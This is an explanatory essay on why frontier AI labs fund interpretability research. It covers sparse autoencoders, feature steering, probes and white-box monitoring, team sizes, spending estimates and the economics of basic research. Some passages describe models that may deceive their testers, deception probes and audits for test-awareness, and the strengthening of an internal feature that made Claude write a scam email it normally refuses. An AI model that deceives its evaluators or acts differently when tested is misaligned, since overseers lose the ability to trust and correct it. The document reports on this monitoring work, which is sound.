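# Why frontier AI labs fund interpretability research with no current product use

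## What is interpretability research, and in what sense does it have no product?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings instead of only its outputs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the main frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), all employ interpretability teams, which publish papers, release free software and increasingly examine their own employers' commercial models. Customers buy almost none of this work. The labs pay for it anyway, and Anthropic has done so since its founding in 2021. Their reasons bear on whether AI companies take up only the safety work that earns them money.

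### Why developers cannot read their own models

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces a score for every possible next word. At each layer the network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values, called weights, and combines the results. A frontier model has billions of weights, and the developer sets them with an automated training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

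Developers design the procedure that trains a model, and the model's internal mechanisms are a by-product. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, note that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities, and almost never do. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts cars, which engineers can design, assess and fix from the specifications of their parts, with trained networks, which cannot easily be broken down into identifiable parts.

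Models are opaque even to the labs that build them. A lab can print out every weight in its model and every intermediate number in a calculation, but the numbers have no labels, and the method behind a right answer may be nothing a person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

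Safety researchers worry mainly about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Testing a model's outputs catches some misalignment, but it works least well against deception, because a model that misleads its testers may give the same answers as one that does not.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Weights stay the same once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a piece of text, so they change with every input. Each position in a layer that holds one of these numbers is called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept.

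Some neurons respond to a single concept, but many do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a researcher faces 25 connections and cannot examine any of them separately. The usual explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

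Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. If a layer has 5,000 neurons, its activations on a given word are a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space, given by a particular weighted mixture of the neurons.

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has to rebuild each list of activations, x, as a sum:

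x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current input, and b is a constant. There are usually far more directions than neurons, so each concept can have its own direction. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. The second goal assumes that any one passage needs only a few of the millions of concepts available. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example that a model will probably use the concept of relativity to answer a question about Einstein, but probably not to write about omelettes.

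Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They, or another AI model, name each feature based on the passages on which it is most active. These names are interpretations and can be wrong. OpenAI warned that many of the features it had extracted were active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their supposed meaning, and that it had no good way to check an interpretation.

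### One concept, found and then strengthened

*Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, published in May 2024, describes how Anthropic researchers extracted features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale. One feature was active whenever the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek or Russian, or was a picture of the bridge.

Up to that point the researchers had only a correlation. To test whether the bridge feature affected the model's output, they set its strength artificially high and let the rest of the network carry on from the altered numbers. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it had none because it was an AI model, while the altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

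Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours as a research demonstration. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The researchers had changed one quantity inside the model's calculation, without instructing it to play a part or retraining it on texts about bridges. The output changed to match, which is good evidence that the feature is part of how the model produces its answers.

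Researchers call this kind of intervention steering, and it also works on more serious concepts. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when the researchers strengthened a feature that was active on scam emails. Steering can also weaken a concept. OpenAI identified a direction linked to a "misaligned persona" and reduced a model's misaligned behaviour by steering away from it.

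### Circuits, probes and monitors

Features show which concepts are present at one point in the calculation, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) traces a simpler circuit, in a small model trained on computer code, that closes a quotation with the same mark that opened it. One part of the circuit records whether the opening mark was single or double, and another copies that record to the end of the string. When the researchers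 removed the rest of the model, the circuit still did the task.

Work of this kind is mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a neural network has learned.

A probe is a much simpler tool. It is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, and the researcher decides in advance which property to look for. To build a deception probe, the researcher collects examples of deceptive and honest text, records the model's activations on each, and finds the direction that best separates the two sets. The researcher can then score any new input by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in that direction and adding the results. A probe can be useful without explaining much. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, not causes, and depend on well-chosen examples. They still count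 probes as part of mechanistic interpretability, but other researchers reserve the term for reverse engineering, so claims about whether "mechanistic interpretability" is useful often depend on what the speaker includes in it.

Some newer methods translate activations directly into sentences instead of looking for individual features. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations, using what the company calls natural language autoencoders. The translations are easy to read, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide from September 2026, points out that the translating model is itself a black box, and that AI models tend to guess when they lack the answer.

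Any of these tools can be used for white-box monitoring, which checks a model's activations for signs of trouble. Black-box monitoring checks only the model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

### How the three teams came about

Much of the field goes back to Chris Olah, who started at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, as an intern in 2015 and moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team. Both employers let him study image-recognition networks. *Zoom In*, the OpenAI team's main statement of its research programme, had no commercial aim. It proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and his colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to the biologist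 Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong. They also acknowledged that many of their peers doubted whether meaningful features existed.

Olah left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the following year with Amodei and others. By Amodei's account, the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and shifted it from images to language. Superposition then held up the work for some time. In October 2023 the team reported that it had extracted coherent features from a very small language model, and the Claude 3 Sonnet work followed seven months later. The team then moved on to circuits, and later to the company's own current models. Anthropic now describes mapping internal mechanisms as its early work and says it increasingly applies its methods to real models. Jack Lindsey leads a "Model Psych" team there. In a profile for MATS,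 a training programme for AI safety researchers, he writes that the team audits production models by checking their activations for signs of deception or awareness of being tested.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability as a subteam of the company's larger safety group. Neel Nanda leads the subteam. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for two of Google's smaller open models, intended for outside researchers. It has since moved most of its effort from sparse autoencoders to work with nearer-term practical benefits. According to his MATS profile, Nanda has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about the more ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability.

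OpenAI continued its interpretability research after Olah left, despite further departures. In June 2024 it published a set of 16 million features from GPT-4, then one of its leading models. Two of the paper's authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month, as Willison noted at the time in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. The study of sparse circuits came out in November 2025. Weeks later, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to investigate why a model gave misaligned answers. In 2026 OpenAI also discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

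### Three meanings of "no product use"

People who say that interpretability has no product use may mean that nobody sells it, that it isn't applied to deployed models, or that nobody uses it, even inside the company. Only the first claim is still nearly true.

The labs sell access to models, and customers do not pay them separately for interpretability. A small market exists elsewhere. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) appears on a website that also advertises a product and has a pricing page. The labs have not ruled out selling interpretability either. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to apply it commercially, especially in industries that value being able to explain decisions, such as mortgage assessment, where the law can require an explanation. He stated this intention partly to goad competitors into spending more on interpretability.

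Some interpretability research is used with deployed models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that DeepMind's interpretability researchers worked on probes and helped to build the safeguards against misuse that now run in production. If product use means use in something a customer buys or touches, a probe that runs alongside a commercial model qualifies, even though the customer does not buy the probe itself and will probably never hear of it.

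Labs use interpretability research internally to train, test, monitor or repair their own models, and this use is now routine enough for them to document it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, drew on probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that translate activations into text. Shah and Farquhar mention tools that quickly show safety researchers how a technique has changed a model's behaviour, and several of DeepMind's alignment projects have used them.

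Full reverse engineering is the kind of interpretability research that comes closest to having no use. OpenAI conceded in November 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's chain of thought, and called its own work on sparse circuits a very ambitious bet. The labs also funded interpretability for years before they had probes in production or system cards in which to report the findings. Today's uses may therefore explain why companies still fund the teams, but not why they set them up, unless someone foresaw those uses.

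### What the companies might be paying for

The labs' own preferred explanation is that their leaders think interpretability makes AI safer and would fund it whether or not it earned money. If this "mission motive" explains the funding, spending should follow the leaders' beliefs about risk and survive long stretches without commercial results, at least where those leaders have the power to protect it.

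Other possible reasons for funding the research do not depend on unusual beliefs. It may give a company's engineers better tools for finding faults in models, which would make it ordinary development work with a long lead time. It may also help the company recruit scientists who would otherwise go to a rival or stay at a university, and it may win the trust of regulators and the public. These are indirect returns, meaning business benefits other than sales of the research itself. The research also has option value, which is the value of being able to use a result later if it proves useful. For example, a lab that already has an interpretability team can move quickly if customers or courts begin to demand explanations.

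These motives can operate together, and a company has an incentive to mention the most flattering one, but they predict different behaviour. A lab that wants better tools should steer its researchers towards current models and drop methods that do not help. A lab that is investing in future sales should keep its most valuable techniques to itself, so this motive makes it hard to explain giving away hundreds of sparse autoencoders. A lab that mainly wants a good reputation should favour results that outsiders can see and enjoy, such as a chatbot that claims to be a bridge, over monitoring work that it never publishes.

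## How large are the teams, and what do they cost?

None of the three labs reports its spending on interpretability or regularly publishes how many people work on it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Google DeepMind's costs in much larger totals. OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts. Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, but its research and development figure covers everything from safety work to training the next Claude. Interpretability spending can therefore only be estimated, and a rough figure for Anthropic is about 1% of its research and development spending. The true share could easily be half or twice that.

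### Counting the people

Anthropic is said to have 40 to 60 interpretability staff, but nobody has published a source for that figure, so it is best treated as a guess. The author lists of the labs' papers are firmer evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, has 27 authors. Such a list can include contractors and colleagues from other teams, and it leaves out team members who were working on other projects. Anthropic has grown quickly since then, so 40 to 60 people by late 2026 is believable, but the paper doesn't establish it.

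The other two teams look smaller. Google DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope has ten authors, two of whom, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, had responsibilities across the company's wider safety group. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in August 2024 that the wider group had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in total, but they gave no headcount for the interpretability subteam. OpenAI's June 2024 paper on GPT-4's features has nine authors, including the two who had just left the company, and its November 2025 paper on sparse circuits has six. Either company could employ more interpretability researchers than these papers list, but no public evidence suggests a team as large as Anthropic's.

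Counts of the whole safety field have similar problems. A 2025 count estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers worldwide. A reader objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked surprisingly small. The compiler explained that they were estimates of how many full-time people each lab would need to do the work described in its research agenda and publications. The count covered teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The compiler conceded that it might be too low, because the labs had grown rapidly and many employees might work on safety part time.

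The second concession matters a good deal for interpretability. An engineer who spends one day a week keeping a probe running on a commercial model is harder to find than a team that publishes under its own name. As the research moves into everyday use, a count of dedicated researchers will miss more of the labour involved.

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Olson called the underlying staffing estimate rough. The comparison is compatible with the 2025 count, since a large airliner holds a few hundred people and many safety researchers work outside the companies. It is little help in estimating the size of interpretability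 teams, because interpretability is only one of several kinds of safety work.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and interpretability is only part of that research. Sales and related work, including engineers who help customers install AI systems, made up 31% at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Denain and Hutcheson warn that advertisements show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. If the advertisements are a fair guide, both companies were adding sales and related staff much faster than researchers of any kind.

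### The budget around the team

Most of a frontier lab's money goes on compute, meaning processing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used figures reported by The Information to break down Anthropic's spending for 2025. Of about $9.7 billion in total, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Compute therefore made up about 70% of spending. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on second-hand reports and on projections made in December 2025.

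The share-offering document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), brought official numbers, and they were much larger. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue over the same period rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion. The company made an operating loss of $693 million. (Its net loss was over $80 billion, but nearly all of that came from revaluing financial instruments as the company became more valuable, and did not involve spending cash.)

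R&D World, a trade magazine, put research and development (R&D) spending in those six months at $9.74 billion, above the figures for Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. Some of this spending is also in the compute bill. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total operating costs of just under $17 billion, but R&D and compute add up to $18.7 billion, so at least $1.7 billion must be counted in both. The overlap is probably several times larger, since training a model is both research and a use of compute.

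Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing than it now uses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, puts the commitments at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems built on Google's AI chips and about $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same total and expects the company to need more. Anthropic can afford to plan on this scale for now because it has raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion at the end of June.

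The closest available figure for interpretability is Anthropic's estimate that all its safety work together used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in September 2026, in a post proposing ways for the public to follow AI development inside the labs, and did not report interpretability separately. It also cautioned that the percentage is a poor measure of overall effort because safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

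Interpretability will look smaller when measured by its share of computing than by its share of staff. A researcher can spend a week working out what a handful of features mean while using very little computing, whereas a training run can occupy thousands of chips with few people involved. Some interpretability work does need a lot of computing, however. Training sparse autoencoders with millions of features on a large model requires first recording that model's activations on an enormous amount of text, and the computing needed rises with the size of the model.

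### Working out a share

The calculation itself is simple:

share = (people × cost per person + compute) ÷ total research and development spending

Anthropic is the only one of the three labs with enough published figures to estimate the cost of its interpretability staff. This estimate assumes a team of 50, the middle of the unsourced range. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives a company-wide average of more than $100,000 a month per employee, or about $1.2 million a year. At that average, the team would cost about $60 million a year, though interpretability specialists may well cost more than the average employee.

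Estimating the compute cost takes several steps, each less certain than the one before. Doubling Anthropic's first-half compute bill gives an annual rate of $17.9 billion. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. If that share held in 2026, research and development would use about $10.8 billion of compute a year, and safety's 6% of that would be about $650 million. The research and development share may have fallen, because Anthropic now serves far more customers.

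Nobody outside the company knows how much of the safety compute goes to interpretability. The share could be as low as a twentieth, or about $30 million, because other safety researchers train and test models, which can use a lot of compute. It could be as high as half, or about $325 million, if the team runs large sparse autoencoders on every new Claude. The central guess here is a fifth, or $130 million.

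Staff and compute then add up to $190 million. Total research and development spending, at the first-half rate, is $19.5 billion a year, so the share is just under 1%. The low and high guesses for compute give shares of about 0.5% and 2%.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Share if halved | Share if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
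| Number of people | 50 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Cost per person | $1.2 million | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Interpretability compute | $130 million | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Total research and development spending | $19.5 billion | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Doubling the estimates for people, pay and compute raises interpretability's share of the total budget to 2.6%, and halving all three lowers it to 0.4%. If the total budget estimate is also off by a factor of two, the share could be as low as about 0.2% or as high as about 5%.

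The often-cited headcount affects the estimate less than one might expect. Even with a team of 100, interpretability's share of spending would stay below 1.5% unless the team's compute also grew. A published figure for interpretability compute would narrow the estimate more than an exact staff list.

The total is also rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Interpretability's full-year share is therefore probably below the first-half estimate, unless the team's own compute more than doubled over the same months.

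For DeepMind and OpenAI, the estimate can cover only salaries, because there is no figure for safety's share of compute. A team of ten at Anthropic's average cost per person would cost $12 million a year before compute. Both companies also pay researchers highly, so this figure is the right order of magnitude, but there is no comparable total to divide it by.

The existence of these teams in 2026 is weak evidence for any one explanation of why labs fund them. At $190 million a year, Anthropic's interpretability work would cost about as much as two days of its five-year leases on Google's chips. A company can spend that much without a strong conviction about safety or a plan to sell the results. A modest improvement in its engineers' tools, or a few good hires who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, might cover the cost.

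Parekh puts Anthropic's 2023 revenue at $41 million, and Josh You puts its compute spending that year at $433 million. If the interpretability team had 15 people who cost $500,000 each (both numbers are guesses), it would have cost $7.5 million, equal to 18% of the company's revenue but less than 2% of its compute spending. Anthropic's revenue was far below its spending, so investors paid the difference, and the company had no deployed probes to justify the team's cost.

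### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Of the three labs, OpenAI made the largest public commitment of resources to AI safety research, but by most accounts it did not keep it. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Interpretability was part of the plan from the start because the team hoped to automate the search for dangerous mechanisms inside models.

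OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would own later. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. The announcement also didn't specify the timing. The team might have had a fifth of the chips throughout the four years, or a fixed amount of computing to use over that period. In the second case, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team very little in the first year.

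Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A source on the team had told TechCrunch much the same. These sources were unnamed, and some may have left unhappy. But Leike's public complaint was consistent with their accounts, and OpenAI did not publish usage figures that could have settled the question.

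OpenAI's interpretability work continued despite the shortfall. The team wrote the paper on GPT-4's features, which OpenAI released after breaking the team up. Interpretability needed far less than a fifth of the company's compute, so it could continue when more ambitious training experiments could not. The reports don't establish how the refusals affected interpretability in particular.

An announced percentage can be a poor guide to what researchers receive. The team's leaders had a public promise from OpenAI, but other executives still decided each week who got the chips, while every product team wanted more of them. Nobody outside the company could check how many the team got.

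Anthropic's 6% refers to compute that safety researchers used, rather than compute they were promised. It is also the company's own estimate for a single week, which could differ a lot from the average if a large safety experiment was running or had just finished. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like this. If they publish the safety share over several months, with interpretability listed separately, the estimate above will no longer need its largest guess.

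## Why do companies ever pay for research they cannot sell?

According to economic theory, companies have little reason to do basic research, which aims to understand something rather than to make a particular product. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out why around 1960. Economists have offered several explanations for why some companies do it anyway. They had chemical firms and telephone monopolies in mind, but most of their explanations also apply to interpretability.

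### The argument that companies should do less

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. Anyone who buys it can copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, if tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, the discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal because of that property, but could hardly charge an inventor who hears of the result and tries related metals. Employees who change jobs also take what they know with them.

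Research is also risky, and insurance doesn't solve this problem, because a firm that was paid for failing would try less hard to succeed. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend less on research than is best for society. He expected the gap to be widest in basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research.

The argument doesn't imply that companies will spend nothing. A company gains from a project whenever

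s × B > C

where B is the project's total value to everyone, s is the share of that value the company can keep, and C is the cost. A project that costs $10 million and is worth $200 million to the world pays for itself if the company keeps more than 5%. For basic research s is small, so companies turn down many projects whose total value far exceeds their cost.

In interpretability, s differs between methods and findings about particular models. A competent rival can easily rebuild a method such as the sparse autoencoder from the published equations. Rivals gain much less from a finding about a particular model, because a list of Claude's features is of little use without Claude's weights. A lab can therefore give away its methods and still keep much of the benefit of applying them to its own models.

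Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, says that when he wrote the original article in 1959, he half accepted the common view that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. His study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked differently from how they had predicted. Shockley's attempt to find out why led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Interpretability research also starts from a device that works for reasons its makers do not understand. Nelson notes that a successful explanation can make it much clearer how to improve the technology, and the company that owns the device is well placed to benefit.

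### What a company gains besides the result

The economist Nathan Rosenberg addressed this question in a 1990 article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* AcaWiki's summary of it gives long time horizons as his main answer. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so it suits established firms that can plan far ahead, and some small ones whose backers accept a small chance of a large payoff. Rosenberg adds that companies have often made basic discoveries by accident while working on applied problems, and that researchers' aims may differ from their employer's. Chris Olah pursued similar interpretability questions at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that his own interests shaped the agenda at least as much as any employer's plans did.

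Rosenberg also argues that a firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, develop a similar idea into a theory. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. Firms build this ability largely by doing research themselves. In simplified form, their model is

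firm's knowledge = own research + a × (leaks from rivals + science from outside the industry)

where a is absorptive capacity, a fraction that rises with the firm's own research. Suppose 100 units of useful knowledge are available outside, and a firm's research raises a from 0.1 to 0.3. The firm gains 20 units even if its own experiments discover nothing.

Leaks still hurt the firm that made the discovery, as Arrow said, but they also give other firms a reason to do their own research, so that they can use what leaks. Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, combining spending data for 1975–77 with a survey of research managers. They expected firms to spend more on research in response to outside knowledge when that knowledge was harder to learn, and they assumed that basic science was harder to use than applied science because it is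 less targeted to a firm's needs. Spending did rise more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending was higher where more knowledge leaked, although this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

Cohen and Levinthal infer that a firm may do basic research mainly to exploit other people's results quickly, or to follow closely as a "fast second" when a rival makes a breakthrough. They also warn that a firm may be unable to recognize later opportunities in a field it neglected early on. If a lab disbanded its interpretability team and a university group then found a reliable way to detect deception, the lab might not recognize the method's value.

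The history of sparse autoencoders fits this account reasonably well, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed Anthropic's first results with large releases of their own within a year. But researchers who believed in the work for its own sake would also have followed each other's papers closely. Absorptive capacity also explains a small team more easily than a large one, because ten good specialists can reproduce most of what others publish. Cohen and Levinthal would partly disagree, because they argue that a fast-moving field takes more people to follow and that a few experts are not enough if their colleagues cannot understand them.

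Later evidence suggests that firms absorb less from published science than the theory implies. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studied changes in federal research budgets that arose from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. University knowledge affected R&D at established firms only when it arrived as an invention or a PhD scientist. If AI labs are similar, they absorb outside interpretability research mainly by hiring the people who did it or buying the companies those people founded. That would make it hard to tell whether labs fund their own research to build absorptive capacity or to help with hiring.

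### Scientists who accept lower pay

Letting scientists publish may also make them cheaper to employ. Comparing salaries across scientists cannot show this, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) compared different job offers to the same person. Stern surveyed 107 biologists, mostly postdoctoral researchers. Of these, 66 had more than one research job offer, for a total of 166 offers, and 123 of those offers had the data needed to compare salaries.

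Across all the job offers, permission to publish made almost no difference to pay. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 on an average salary of just over $60,000. The gap was smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern excluded academic jobs. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* kept the conclusion that scientists give up pay to do science, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

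Stern distinguishes two reasons a company might let its scientists publish. Scientists may accept lower pay because they want to publish, or the company may get earlier access to discoveries and share some of the gain with its scientists as higher pay. The pay gap he measured is the net result of both, so among these biologists the preference for science lowered pay more than any sharing of gains raised it.

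A pay discount of this size could not cover the cost of an interpretability team. If 50 researchers who would otherwise earn $1.2 million each accepted 25% less, Anthropic would save $15 million a year, against an estimated total cost of about $190 million. Hiring benefits can justify the whole cost only if the team also attracts people who do other work for the company. If its presence led other employees to accept 10% less, Anthropic would need about 1,600 of them to cover the cost. A handful of exceptional recruits might also be worth that much, but their value is very hard to measure.

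### Why most corporate laboratories shrank

American manufacturers employed fewer than 3,000 scientists and engineers in 1921 and nearly 46,000 in 1946, according to *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018). At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with PhDs. By the 1980s, executives were more likely to think of Xerox than of Bell Labs. Xerox's PARC laboratory had produced many inventions from which the company failed to profit. Research, as opposed to product development, fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Arora and colleagues suggest that large firms had less reason to do their own research because universities and the start-ups they produced had become an attractive alternative source of inventions.

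*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* finds that companies in the 1920s and 1930s invested in research because inventions increasingly depended on science and American universities lagged behind. These companies tended to be large and close to the scientific frontier, in industries with few competitors. Frontier AI labs resemble them more than they resemble the typical corporation of 2015, because there are few such labs and university researchers cannot inspect the weights of Claude or GPT models. However, outsiders can study open models, and start-ups such as Goodfire now work on interpretability. If outside research becomes good enough, a lab that wants only the results could buy them and shrink its own team.

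Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. Their paper, *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. They treated citations in a company's own patents as a sign of internal use and citations in rivals' patents as a sign of leaks. In a 2020 manuscript, they also reported that citations by rivals had grown faster than internal ones. These results may not transfer directly to AI research, which patents record poorly because a lab can run a probe on its models without patenting anything.

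An ordinary company is worse off when rivals use its research, but a lab with a safety mission can benefit. If its leaders fear that another company's model could cause a catastrophe, they should be glad when their safety techniques leak and rivals adopt them. A purely commercial lab might share this view to some extent, because an accident at one lab could bring stricter regulation for all of them.

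### What it is worth to keep the option open

Research can also be worth funding because it lets a company make a better decision later. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) describes how a small British company, Power Jets, spent about $100,000 between 1936 and mid-1939 to show that Frank Whittle's jet engine was practical. Getting the engine ready for use cost many times as much, but by then its backers knew the basic design worked.

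A break-even calculation shows how large a later payoff would have to be. The following numbers are illustrative, except that the annual cost is close to the estimate for Anthropic:

- The team costs $200 million a year.
- The research takes five years to become useful.
- It has a 10% chance of success.
- The discount rate, which reflects how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar now, is 10%.

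If the lab pays at the end of each year and a success pays off at the end of the last one, the break-even value is

V = C × [(1 + r)ᵀ − 1] ÷ (r × p)

where C is the annual cost, r the discount rate, T the number of years and p the probability of success. Five payments of $200 million, with interest, add up to $1.22 billion. Dividing by 10% gives $12.2 billion. The payoff has to be extra profit or avoided loss that the lab would not have had without its own team, so anything it could have copied from other people's papers does not count.

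Waiting ten years instead of five raises the break-even value to $31.9 billion, and a 5% chance of success raises it to $24.4 billion. Doubling the discount rate to 20% raises it only to $14.9 billion.

The calculation so far assumes that the lab commits to all five years. Suppose instead that it can stop after two. There is a 30% chance that the early results look promising, in which case the research has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Otherwise the lab closes the project. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but the lab now pays for the last three years only if the early results look promising, so the break-even value falls to $7.6 billion. A lab that would continue regardless of the early results should use the higher figure.

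At its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take in $12.2 billion in about four and a half months. Revenue is not profit, but a payoff of that size is imaginable. In 2023, a team that cost $7.5 million a year, the guess used earlier, would have needed a payoff of about $460 million, or eleven times the company's revenue that year. The option would have looked worth buying only to people who expected the company to become very large.

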